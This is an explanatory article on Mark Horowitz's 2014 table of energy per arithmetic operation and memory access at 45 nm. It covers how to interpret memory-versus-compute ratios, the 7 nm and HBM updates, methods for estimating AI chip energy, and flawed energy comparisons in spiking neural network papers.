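# Horowitz's 2014 energy-per-operation table and its use in estimating the limits of AI computing

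## What the 2014 table says and how to read it

Horowitz's energy table lists how much energy a computer chip uses for a single addition, multiplication or memory read. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, presented it in February 2014 in the opening keynote of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a yearly meeting of chip designers in San Francisco. The figures are for chips made at the 45 nm process node, or generation of chip manufacturing. Lecturers, chip companies and forecasters still copy the table, mostly to show that fetching data from external memory takes hundreds to tens of thousands of times as much energy as computing with it. The range is that wide because people compare different things, which also leads to many mistakes in using the table.

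### The argument of the keynote

When part of a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, write the energy of one such event as ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Engineers call this dynamic energy. For about thirty years, chipmakers shrank transistors and lowered the supply voltage in step, a practice called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard. If a new generation of chips makes every dimension and the voltage 30% smaller, capacitance falls by 30%, the square of the voltage falls by about half, and each switching event uses about a third as much energy. A chip of the same area can then hold twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast while giving off about the same heat, since 2 × 1.4 × 0.34 is about 1.

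Then the voltage stopped falling, because cutting it further meant lowering the transistor's threshold voltage, below which the transistor counts as off. A lower threshold lets more current leak through while the transistor is off, and the leakage depends on temperature, which does not shrink along with the transistor. Without the voltage cut, the calculation above becomes 2 × 1.4 × 0.7, and heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's AI chips, Jouppi (2025) puts the end of Dennard scaling at around 2004.

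Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, concluded that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on computing performance. Lipsky (2014), in *ISSCC Keynote*, a news report for EE Times, wrote that Horowitz put the power ceiling at around 100 watts for desktops and servers, 30 for laptops and 1 to 3 for phones. Operations per second equal watts divided by joules per operation, so under a fixed ceiling, designers can raise performance only by lowering the energy per operation. The table's unit is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. A 100-watt chip can do 27 trillion operations a second if each takes 3.7 pJ, but only 77 billion if each takes 1,300 pJ.

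Horowitz's remedy was specialised hardware, and he wanted tools that would let a chipmaker's customers, who know the application, help design it. According to Lipsky's report, he also asked for better algorithms. Horowitz (2023) kept to his diagnosis in *Life Post Moore's Law*, describing the scaling that made computing cheaper as "now broken", while people who write software still expected some future computer to handle whatever complexity they added.

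### The figures

The table covers two kinds of memory. SRAM is fast memory on the processor chip, used for caches, the small stores that hold recently used data. DRAM is the dense main memory on separate chips. In 2014 a processor normally reached it through DDR, an interface that runs across the circuit board.

The table also covers two kinds of number. An integer format stores whole numbers, here in 8 or 32 bits. A floating-point format stores a number roughly as scientific notation does, with a fraction and an exponent, so it covers a much wider range. FP32 uses 32 bits and FP16 uses 16.

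Several later sources reproduce the figures. John Hennessy, also of Stanford, showed the memory rows and some of the arithmetic rows in a January 2026 talk, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*. He credited them to "Horowitz [2016]", but the numbers are the same as in the 2014 table. Alameldeen and Shriraman's 2023 university lecture slides, *Domain-Specific Architecture I*, include all the arithmetic rows and the cache sizes. Lee and Bruck give the supply voltage (0.9 V) and the width of the DRAM access (64 bits).

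| Operation (45 nm, 0.9 V) | Energy (pJ) | Later source |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | Hennessy; Alameldeen and Shriraman |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | Hennessy; Alameldeen and Shriraman |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | Alameldeen and Shriraman |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | Alameldeen and Shriraman |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | Alameldeen and Shriraman |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | Alameldeen and Shriraman |
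| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | Hennessy; Alameldeen and Shriraman |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | Hennessy; Alameldeen and Shriraman |
| 64-bit read, 8 KB cache | 10 | Hennessy |
| 64-bit read, 32 KB cache | 20 | Hennessy |
| 64-bit read, 1 MB cache | 100 | Hennessy |
| 64-bit DRAM access | 1,300–2,600 | Hennessy; Lee and Bruck |

An adder handles its bits one column at a time, so quadrupling the width takes about three to four times the energy. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so quadrupling the width takes about sixteen times the energy (3.1 pJ instead of 0.2 pJ). A 32-bit multiplication uses only slightly more energy in floating point than in integer arithmetic, but a 32-bit addition uses nine times as much, because the circuit has to shift one number until the exponents match and then normalize and round the result. Neural networks consist mostly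 of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The table has no row for a MAC, but adding its FP32 figures for multiplication and addition gives 4.6 pJ.

The energy needed to read a cache grows roughly with the length of its wires. According to course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, a wire's capacitance grows in proportion to its length, and a larger memory has longer wires. A square block of memory with four times the capacity has sides twice as long, and the 32 KB cache takes twice as much energy to read as the 8 KB one. The 1 MB cache is 32 times larger than the 32 KB cache and takes five times as much energy to read, close to the square root of 32. Reading from DRAM takes at least 13 times as much energy as reading the 1 MB cache, since the data has to leave one chip, cross a circuit board and enter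 another.

### What an instruction costs

The keynote also showed that a general-purpose processor (CPU) spends far more energy fetching and managing an instruction than on the arithmetic itself, a result that gets less attention outside chip design. Jouppi cites slide 33 of the keynote for this, and lecture slides from IIT Guwahati reproduce the breakdown with credit to Horowitz. One add instruction uses about 70 pJ. Reading the instruction from its cache takes 25 pJ, and accessing the register file, the small set of slots that hold the numbers in current use, takes 6 pJ. Nearly all of the remaining 39 pJ goes to control, the circuitry that decodes instructions, selects which can run in parallel and tracks them. Hennessy's version agrees, with 20 to 40 pJ of control per instruction.

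The 32-bit addition accounts for only 0.1 pJ of the 70 pJ. The same slides give a figure of under 1 pJ for the operation on a chip built only for that job. Horowitz therefore proposes specialised chips, which can either leave out most of the 70 pJ or spread it over hundreds of operations started by a single instruction. Google's TPU, which Jouppi helped to design, uses the second method.

The 70 pJ overhead is about 2,300 times the energy of an 8-bit addition but 19 times that of an FP32 multiplication. This dependence on the operation explains why *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives a range as wide as 10 to 4,000 times a simple operation, while the Pennsylvania notes give a single figure of 100.

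*Snitch* (2020), a paper on a small energy-saving processor, provides a later figure to compare with Horowitz's 70 pJ per instruction. It starts with a 64-bit processor at 22 nm computing a dot product, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. Each pair takes five instructions and 317 pJ, or about 63 pJ per instruction. The floating-point unit, which does the useful work, uses 28 pJ of the total, and loading numbers and running the loop use the other 289 pJ. The per-instruction figure is surprisingly close to Horowitz's given that the node is two generations newer, though the processors differ and the match may be partly luck.

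The computer architect David Patterson's slide heading "It's the memory, stupid" is fair for a specialised chip that has already eliminated its instruction overhead, but whether it holds for an ordinary CPU depends on the program. One DRAM access uses 1,300 pJ, about as much energy as 19 instructions at 70 pJ each, so a program that runs more than 19 instructions for every 64 bits it fetches from DRAM uses more energy on instructions than on DRAM.

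### How to read a ratio

Two ratios from the table are widely quoted. One DRAM access uses about 350 times as much energy as an FP32 multiplication (1,300 ÷ 3.7), and about 43,000 times as much as an 8-bit addition (1,300 ÷ 0.03). Both are correct. They differ only because they compare the same DRAM figure with different operations, so a ratio means very little unless the operation is named.

Other authors get different ratios. Lee and Bruck divide the DRAM energy by 4 pJ, roughly the figure for the most energy-intensive arithmetic operation in the table, and get 325 to 650. Onur Mutlu, who works on computer memory, shows a slide on which a memory access uses about 100 to 1,000 times the energy of a "complex addition", followed by a chart with DRAM at 640 pJ and an integer addition at 0.1 pJ, a ratio of 6,400. A writer can therefore make memory look much worse by choosing which figures to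 compare.

Part of the spread comes from ignoring the width of the numbers. A 64-bit access delivers two FP32 numbers, enough for one multiplication, or eight 8-bit numbers, enough for four additions. Comparing the whole access with a single 8-bit addition therefore counts the energy of fetching six numbers that the addition doesn't use.

A fair comparison of DRAM access with arithmetic multiplies the DRAM energy per bit by the number of bits the operation uses. A DRAM access at 1,300 pJ for 64 bits takes about 20 pJ per bit, or 163 pJ per byte. At the upper end of the range, it takes about 41 pJ per bit, or 325 pJ per byte. The table below makes this comparison at the lower DRAM figure, assuming that both inputs come from DRAM and the chip uses each of them once.

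| Operation | One 64-bit DRAM access ÷ operation | DRAM energy for its two inputs ÷ operation |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 43,000 | 11,000 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| FP16 addition | 3,300 | 1,600 |
| FP32 addition | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 6,500 | 1,600 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 420 | 420 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1,200 | 590 |
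| FP32 multiplication | 350 | 350 |

Matching the widths cuts the ratio for 8-bit addition from 43,000 to about 11,000. The remaining difference is real, because narrowing the operands reduces the energy of arithmetic faster than the energy of accessing data. The multiplication rows matter more than the addition rows for AI work because every MAC contains a multiplication. Their matched ratios range from about 350 to 1,600.

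Converting to energy per bit also makes different memories comparable. In *Processor Memory Integration*, a talk from the chip company AMD, Wittig (2026) quotes about 12 pJ per bit for memory on the circuit board and about 3.5 for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM in the same package as an AI processor. Per-access figures could be confusing because the bus widths differ. According to Stanford's *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025), a CPU reaches its DRAM over a 64-bit bus and a graphics processor reaches HBM over a 1,024-bit one. Wittig's figure for memory on the circuit board is below Horowitz's 20 pJ per bit, which is plausible.

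Lee and Bruck define their constant as the energy to move one bit one metre, divided by the energy of one operation, but the values they report are for a 64-bit access over what they estimate is about a centimetre. Their figure of 325 to 650 is a valid ratio of one DRAM access to one multiplication, but it should not be used in a formula written for bits and metres.

A second version of the table, which lists memory reads of 32 bits instead of 64, adds to the confusion. Alameldeen and Shriraman give 5 pJ for the 8 KB cache, 10 for 32 KB, 100 for 1 MB and 640 for DRAM. Sze's *Data Movement Dominates Energy Consumption* and Mutlu's chart have the same 5 and 640. The DRAM figure uses only the bottom of Horowitz's range, 20 pJ per bit. The figures for the two smaller caches are half their 64-bit values, but the 1 MB entry is still the 64-bit figure. As a result, a DRAM read takes 13 times as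 much energy as a 1 MB cache read in the original table, but 6.4 times as much in the second version.

Halving the cache figures was doubtful anyway. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) finds that going from 16-bit to 64-bit fetches raises the energy of an on-chip memory by only 1.5 times, because much of the energy is used regardless of how many bits are read. If that holds for the 8 KB cache, a 32-bit read takes nearer 8 pJ than 5. Per-bit figures are therefore safe for bulk DRAM traffic but less reliable for small SRAM reads. They can also understate the energy of small DRAM reads, because DDR memory typically delivers 64 bytes at a time. That takes around 10,400 pJ at the lower rate, even if the program uses only 4 of those bytes.

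Register figures also vary. Mutlu's chart gives 1 pJ, while Hennessy gives 6 pJ. Hennessy notes that energy rises roughly in proportion to a register file's size and its number of ports, the connections that let several circuits use it at once. The two figures may therefore describe different designs.

### What the table leaves out

Each row gives the energy of one operation. A chip also draws static power, mostly leakage, whenever it is switched on, and DRAM has to keep refreshing its contents. The table has no row for sending data between chips or servers, which large AI systems do constantly, or for cooling the building and converting its electricity. An estimate made by adding up the rows will therefore be lower than the energy use measured by a meter.

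The table also doesn't show how often each operation happens, which is the more serious gap for most arguments. Suppose 99 of 100 reads find their data in the 8 KB cache and one goes to DRAM. The cache reads use 990 pJ and the DRAM access uses at least 1,300 pJ, so DRAM accounts for more than half of the energy. If only one read in a thousand goes to DRAM, its share falls to about 12%, even though the energy per access is the same. Whether memory dominates therefore depends on the program and the size of the cache, and the 2014 figures specify neither.

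The table's energy figures apply to one process node and one voltage, 0.9 V. Dynamic energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the same circuits would use about 40% less of it at 0.7 V.

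## How to update the figures for newer chips

Since the 45 nm generation, chipmakers have lowered the voltage a little and made the circuits much smaller, which has reduced the energy in some rows of Horowitz's table far more than in others. Anyone updating the table therefore has to look up arithmetic, on-chip memory, wires and external memory separately. The first three depend mainly on the processor's node. External memory sits on its own chips, so its energy depends on the type of memory and the interface, and a newer processor does little to reduce it.

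### Why wires lag behind logic

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts transistor switching and wire switching as separate sources of energy use. The energy of each is ½CV², but the capacitance C behaves differently in transistors and wires.

The input of a transistor acts as a tiny capacitor. Its capacitance grows with its area and falls as its insulating layer gets thicker. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking every dimension by 30% halves the area and thins the insulator by 30%, which together reduce the capacitance by 30%.

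The University of Pennsylvania notes give a wire's capacitance as C = εWL/d, where W is the wire's width, L its length, d its distance from the next conductor and ε a constant of the insulating material. Shrinking everything by 30% cuts W and d equally, so the capacitance of each millimetre of wire stays the same, and the wire's total capacitance falls only if the wire gets shorter. Wires inside an adder get shorter because the whole adder shrinks, but a wire that crosses the chip doesn't, because designers use the freed space for more circuits and the chip stays about the same size.

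Lowering the voltage is then the only way to save energy on a long wire. The same notes use a capacitance of 1.7 picofarads per centimetre, so switching one centimetre of wire takes 0.69 pJ at 0.9 V and 0.42 pJ at 0.7 V, a gain of 1.65 times regardless of transistor size. This is consistent with McLellan (2021), who in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* puts the improvement in energy per unit length of wire between 45 nm and 7 nm at less than twofold. Borkar (2013) projected an "almost flat" supply voltage from 45 nm to 5 nm, which would leave little room for larger savings.

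Horowitz's table has no row for wires, so an updated version should add one. In a 2019 keynote, Pawlowski gave a figure of 180 pJ for moving 256 bits across 10 mm of a 10 nm chip, or 0.7 pJ per bit. That is six times the 30 pJ used to read 256 bits from a small cache on the same chip. A 64-bit floating-point operation took about 7.5 pJ.

On-chip memory is somewhere between logic and wires in how well it scales. The energy of a read depends mostly on the memory's wires, which shorten only as fast as the memory cells shrink, and SRAM cells have shrunk slowly. McLellan reports that SRAM capacity per square millimetre at 7 nm was about five times lower than ideal scaling from 65 nm would have given. If we treat node names as true lengths, ideal scaling would have increased capacity 86 times, so the real gain was around 17 times.

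### The 7 nm table

In 2021 Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google published a 7 nm version of Horowitz's table in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, a paper about one of the company's AI chips. Their table lists the new figures beside the 45 nm ones.

| Operation | 45 nm (pJ) | 7 nm (pJ) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 0.007 | 4.3× |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.3× |
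| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.5× |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.4× |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 0.07 | 2.9× |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 1.48 | 2.1× |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 0.34 | 3.2× |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 | 2.8× |
| 64-bit read, 8 KB SRAM | 10 | 7.5 | 1.3× |
| 64-bit read, 32 KB SRAM | 20 | 8.5 | 2.4× |
| 64-bit read, 1 MB SRAM | 100 | 14 | not comparable |
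| 64-bit access, DDR3 or DDR4 | 1,300 | 1,300 | none |
| 64-bit access, HBM2 | – | 250–450 | – |

The 7 nm column also covers bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI that has the range of FP32 but fewer digits of precision. An addition takes 0.11 pJ and a multiplication 0.21 pJ. Multiplication takes less energy than in FP16 because bfloat16 has a shorter fraction.

Two of the table's footnotes affect how to use it. According to one, the 1 MB figures compare different designs, so the apparent sevenfold gain isn't an effect of the node. The table's figures support this, since reading the 1 MB memory takes five times as much energy as reading the 32 KB one at 45 nm, but only 1.6 times as much at 7 nm. A designer can get a result like this by dividing a large memory into small blocks and switching on only the block that holds the data. According to the other footnote, the DRAM figures cover only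 the interface, so they leave out other energy that a memory module uses.

Arithmetic's energy use fell faster than that of small memories. One read from the 8 KB memory used as much energy as 2.7 FP32 multiplications at 45 nm, and as much as 5.7 at 7 nm. Data movement therefore takes a growing share of the energy even if a chip designer eliminates every trip to external memory. McLellan's summary of the paper describes logic as relatively "free". Wire speed also improved slowly, so Google replaced the single large core of its first TPU with two smaller cores in each of the next two generations.

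### Chips newer than 7 nm

Public figures for later nodes are scattered. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) simulated a laid-out 5 nm circuit gate by gate and got 0.246 pJ for a multiply-accumulate in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. They also write that each new process improves logic much faster than wires and memory, which continues the pattern in the 7 nm table.

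For a 3 nm chip with no published measurements, the 7 nm arithmetic figures are a reasonable upper bound. The SRAM and wire figures should stay close to their 7 nm values unless the designer has changed the layout. This method is cautious, but dividing by the ratio of the node numbers is much worse. From 45 nm to 7 nm, that would cut the energy by a factor of 6.4 and give 0.58 pJ for an FP32 multiplication, when the real figure is 1.31 pJ.

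Choosing the row that matches the chip's number format usually matters more than adjusting for the node. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) breaks down a thousandfold rise in the inference performance of NVIDIA's chips over ten years. Moving from 28 nm to 5 nm contributed a factor of about 2.5, while shorter number formats contributed about 16, instructions that do more work at once 12.5, and skipping zeros about 2. These are gains in speed, but number format also matters more than the node for energy. Replacing an FP32 multiplication with an 8-bit one at 45 nm cuts energy by a factor of 18, while moving the FP32 multiplication to 7 nm cuts it by a factor of 2.8.

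### External memory

The 7 nm table shows no improvement in energy for DDR memory. The savings in memory energy came from HBM, which sits in the processor's package, so each bit travels a much shorter distance. Stacking memory directly on the logic, as some have proposed, would shorten that distance further.

McLellan reports that DRAM access improved 6.3 times and attributes this to HBM, but dividing the table's 1,300 pJ by its HBM2 range gives an improvement of only 2.9 to 5.2 times. A gain of 6.3 times would need a starting point of about 1,600 to 2,800 pJ, so the calculation may have used a higher value from Horowitz's original range of 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. The 2.9 to 5.2 range is safer to use because readers can check it against the table.

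*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives "ballpark" figures for the power and bandwidth of current memory. Dividing power by bandwidth gives energy per byte. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation, uses 40 W at 1,638 gigabytes a second, which is 24.4 pJ per byte or about 195 pJ per 64 bits. A DDR5 module uses 12 W at 51 gigabytes a second, or about 1,880 pJ per 64 bits. LPDDR5, a low-power version of DDR developed for phones, uses 3 W at the same bandwidth, or about 470 pJ per 64 bits.

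These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 7 nm table, because they cover the power of a whole module, including refresh and leakage, not just the interface. This is probably why DDR5 looks worse here than DDR4 does in the 2021 table. Lee and Bruck keep the older value of about 1,300 pJ for DDR5, although they also say it uses about 20% less power than DDR4, which would reduce the value to about 1,040 pJ.

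The calculation also assumes that the memory runs at full bandwidth. Suppose that the DDR5 module draws 4 of its 12 W regardless of traffic, and that the other 8 W are proportional to traffic. At a quarter of the bandwidth, the module would draw 6 W, and each 64-bit access would take twice as much energy as at full bandwidth.

Published figures for HBM disagree by about a factor of two. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a processor to run reasoning models, cites a reported 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. That is 220 pJ per 64 bits, close to the 3.5 pJ per bit that Wittig quotes. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured much higher figures on real hardware. They ran a power-intensive test on three Nvidia H200 processors, whose HBM3E used an average of 248 W per processor. Nvidia rates the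 H200's memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, so this comes to at least 410 pJ per 64 bits. For HBM4, they project 6.24 to 6.73 pJ per bit, or 400 to 430 pJ per 64 bits, about twice the value from Ma and Patterson's table.

Part of the disagreement comes from the data being sent. A wire uses switching energy only when its value changes, so a long run of zeros takes less energy to send than a pattern that keeps alternating. In tests on 36 older HBM2 chips, Olgun and colleagues changed only the pattern of bits being read, and the average current ranged from 1,718 to 3,556 milliamps. Location had a smaller effect, with reads from the parts of a chip that probably have longer internal wires drawing about 8% more current than reads from other parts.

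| Memory | Energy per 64 bits (pJ) | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 or DDR4 | 1,300 | Interface | Jouppi and colleagues, 2021 |
| DDR5 | 1,880 | Module at full bandwidth | Ma and Patterson |
| LPDDR5 | 470 | Module at full bandwidth | Ma and Patterson |
| Low-power DRAM, about 2019 | 525 | Memory chip and processor side | Pawlowski |
| HBM2 | 250–450 | Interface | Jouppi and colleagues, 2021 |
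| HBM3E | 220 | Reported value | *RPU* |
| HBM3E in an H200 | 410 | Memory power in a demanding test | Olgun and colleagues |
| HBM4 | 195 | Stack at full bandwidth | Ma and Patterson |
| HBM4 | 400–430 | Projected read energy | Olgun and colleagues |

Pawlowski's entry shows how much a figure can depend on which circuits the measurement includes. The DRAM chip accounts for 375 of the 525 pJ, and the circuits on the processor's side of the connection account for the other 150. For an AI accelerator with HBM, current figures fall between 200 and 430 pJ. If the choice of value within that range would change an estimate's conclusion, the estimate needs a measurement of the actual workload.

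### How the gap between memory and arithmetic changed

At 45 nm, one DDR access used as much energy as about 350 FP32 multiplications. At 7 nm, it used as much as about 990, because the energy per multiplication fell but the energy per DDR access didn't. Using HBM2 instead of DDR lowered the ratio to between 190 and 340. The table below adds number formats with fewer bits, again counting only the bits that each multiplication needs.

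| Multiplication | DDR, 45 nm | DDR, 7 nm | HBM2, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 1,600 | 4,600 | 890–1,600 |
| FP16 | 590 | 1,900 | 370–660 |
| FP32 | 350 | 990 | 190–340 |

At all three widths, HBM2 brought the ratio of memory-access energy to arithmetic energy back to roughly what Horowitz reported in 2014, or somewhat below it. His argument about data movement therefore still holds for AI accelerators, though both energies are now several times smaller. In an ordinary server with DDR memory, the ratio is now almost three times his figure.

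### Common mistakes

The 2021 paper's average improvement of 2.6 times is a poor estimate for most rows. It is the geometric mean of the improvements in the eight arithmetic rows and the two smaller SRAM rows. Dividing the 2014 figures by 2.6 gives 1.4 pJ for an FP32 multiplication, which is close to the true figure. But it also gives 3.8 pJ for an 8 KB read, half the true figure, and 500 pJ for a DDR access, which still takes 1,300 pJ. Dividing every row by the same number also keeps the ratios between them as they were in 2014, so this method can't show whether memory has become a bigger problem.

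The opposite mistake is to keep using the old memory figure. Patel and Singh's August 2026 survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, gives 1,300 to 2,600 pJ as the energy of a 64-bit DRAM access "in modern process technologies", against a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. The chart's caption describes the process as both "modern" and 45 nm class, though 45 nm was already old when Horowitz gave the keynote. The range is still about right for a DDR5 module, but it is three to thirteen times too high for the HBM in most of the accelerators the survey covers.

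Their conclusion that moving data takes far more energy than computing with it still holds, because their arithmetic figure is also out of date and the errors partly cancel when the two are compared. An estimate of power in watts keeps the full error in the memory figure. At 1,300 pJ per 64 bits, the H200's memory would need 780 W to run at its rated bandwidth. The whole processor has a power limit of 700 W, and Olgun and colleagues measured 248 W for the memory.

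## How to estimate an AI workload's energy from the table

A chip's energy use is the sum of many small events, so anyone who can count the events can estimate the total. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the arithmetic operations, with a separate count for each number format.
2. Count the bytes that move to or from each level of memory, and between chips if the workload uses several.
3. Multiply each count by the energy for that format or memory on that generation of chip, and add up the results.
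4. Add the chip's static power multiplied by the running time.

In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) write the same calculation as E = ΣNᵢeᵢ + PT, where Nᵢ is the number of events of one kind, eᵢ is the energy of each, P is the static power and T is the running time. They tested it on language models running on NVIDIA's A100, a 7 nm graphics processor (GPU). They took the energies of the chip's parts from published measurements and adjusted nothing to fit the models. Across 127 runs on a single A100, their predictions differed from the measured energy by an average of 3.4% for inference (running a trained model) and 4.4% for training.

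The method works if the energies come from the right chip. The 7 nm table gives 0.5 pJ for an FP16 multiplication and addition, but a MAC in the A100's matrix units takes 1.4 pJ. In its vector units, which handle work other than matrix multiplication, a MAC takes 26 pJ, probably because each instruction there starts much less arithmetic. Reading from HBM takes 13.1 pJ per bit, or about 840 pJ per 64 bits, roughly two to three times the figure in the 7 nm table. The memory itself accounts for only 4.6 pJ per bit, and the rest is overhead on the processor. Estimates from Horowitz's table or Google's update are therefore likely to be too low for a GPU.

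Memory traffic is the hardest to count, because it depends on what the caches hold at each moment. Karfakis and colleagues tested several ways of predicting the A100's HBM traffic against readings from the chip's counters. The average error was 263% when they assumed no cache, 44% when they assumed an infinitely large one, and 5% when they tracked what the real cache would hold.

Arithmetic counts can also be too low, because the matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros. When the A100 served a language model to a few users at a time, it performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. The padding and the on-chip traffic it caused used up to a fifth of the dynamic energy. Running time is also a poor guide to energy use. A100 runs whose times were within 10% of each other differed in energy by up to a factor of 6.6.

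### Reuse

For a quick estimate, one formula combines arithmetic and external memory:

energy per operation = arithmetic energy + fetch energy ÷ reuse

Reuse is the number of operations a chip performs on a piece of data each time it fetches that data from external memory. The table below shows the formula's results for MACs at 45 nm, with DRAM at 20 pJ per bit, assuming that one input comes from DRAM and the other is already stored near the arithmetic units.

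| Reuse | FP32 MAC (pJ) | 8-bit integer MAC (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 655 | 163 |
| 10 | 70 | 17 |
| 100 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 0.46 |

Fetching a value from memory takes as much energy as the arithmetic done with it if the value is used about 140 times in FP32, or about 540 times as an 8-bit integer. Switching from FP32 to 8-bit integers saves energy at every level of reuse, but each value must then be used almost four times as often to keep fetching from taking more energy than arithmetic.

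Software can greatly increase reuse. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ MACs on 2n² numbers, but a simple program rereads the whole second matrix for every row of the first, so it fetches about one number per MAC. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, which Horowitz co-wrote, describes the usual remedy, called blocking. The program splits the matrices into b × b blocks that fit on the chip and finishes with each block before fetching the next, which cuts memory accesses to 2n³/b + 2n². For matrices 4,096 numbers wide and blocks 256 wide, accesses fall from 69 billion to 570 million, and reuse rises to about 120 MACs per access.

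According to the same paper, on-chip memory has to supply more than 99% of reads, or DRAM will dominate the memory energy. Adding on-chip memory reduces memory energy until leakage from the extra memory cancels the gain. In the paper's model of a chip for matrix multiplication, memory energy fell from about 1,000 pJ per multiply-add with almost no on-chip memory to about 20 pJ with 100 square millimetres of it. In most of the best designs, memory and arithmetic each took about half of the energy. Running more operations in parallel doesn't reduce memory energy, because each access still takes the same amount.

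The core of Google's first TPU is a 256 × 256 grid of multipliers and adders that reuses each number by passing it from cell to cell and using it in a MAC at each one. At 45 nm, reading one byte from a 1 MB cache takes about 12.5 pJ, some 40 times as much as an 8-bit MAC. Spread over 256 MACs, that read energy adds only 0.05 pJ to each. Jouppi more cautiously estimates that the grid reuses fetched data over 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. The grid also needs no complex control logic, which removes most of the instruction overhead described in Horowitz's keynote.

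The workload limits how often even good hardware can reuse data. A language model reads a prompt all at once, so one fetch of a weight can serve thousands of tokens (words or word fragments). It writes its answer one token at a time, and for a single user it has to fetch every weight again for each token. If it serves several users together, which is called batching, each fetch serves one token per user. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), an estimation method for NVIDIA's H100, therefore treats the prompt and the answer separately.

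### Spiking neural networks

Research on spiking neural networks contains the clearest misuse of the table. The units in these networks exchange all-or-nothing signals, called spikes, over several time steps. The chip adds a weight when a spike arrives and does nothing otherwise, so it rarely has to multiply. Many papers assign 4.6 pJ to each MAC in a conventional network (3.7 for the multiplication and 0.9 for the addition) and 0.9 pJ to each addition in a spiking one, and leave out the energy used by memory.

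Guo, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Joint A-SNN*, used the table's energy figures to compare conventional and spiking versions of an image classifier. The conventional version needed 187 million MACs per image, while the spiking version needed 73.4 million additions and 3.5 million multiplications. They reported that the spiking version used 12.5 times less energy. Their energies are a thousand times too large for these counts, which doesn't affect the ratio. But they also counted the energy of the addition in each MAC twice for the conventional version. With that corrected, the spiking version uses between 10 and 11 times less energy.

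Unlike many others, Guo and colleagues looked at data movement, though they left out the weights. The spiking version moved twice as much data, and counting that movement at the cache energies they assume would lower its advantage to between four and nine times.

The choice of conventional network to compare against matters more. Both energy figures are for FP32, but conventional networks can also be quantized to 8-bit integers. In the same table, an 8-bit multiplication plus a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.3 pJ, a third of the energy of one FP32 addition. At 0.3 pJ each, the conventional classifier's MACs take 56 microjoules, less than the 82 microjoules of the spiking version. The spiking network could use integer additions too, at 0.1 pJ each, and its arithmetic would then take less energy than the conventional network's again. But arithmetic would take so little energy in both networks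 that memory could determine which one uses less overall.

In *STEP*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of a 30-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They counted the energy used by memory and included a quantized competitor.

| Version | Arithmetic (mJ) | Memory (mJ) | Total (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Quantized | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
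| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking version used less energy for arithmetic but 4% more in total, because each of its units keeps a running sum of its inputs that the chip has to access at every time step. Even so, the comparison favors spiking, because it uses the energy of FP32 additions for the quantized network's arithmetic. With integer energies for both (0.3 pJ per MAC and 0.1 pJ per spike addition), the quantized version would use about 3 mJ and the spiking version about 7 mJ.

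Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, made a more careful comparison by pairing each spiking network with a quantized one of equal capacity. For example, a unit that can fire once in each of 15 time steps can send any count from 0 to 15, which a conventional network can represent in four bits. On typical spiking hardware, a network with five time steps saved energy only if its units fired less than 5.7% of the time. That threshold depends heavily on the energy of moving data, and it ranged from 3.4% to 10.8% when they varied their energy figures by 50% in either direction. Spiking transformers, which fire much more often, used 1.5 times as much energy as their quantized versions when run for three time steps and 3.8 times as much when run for 15.

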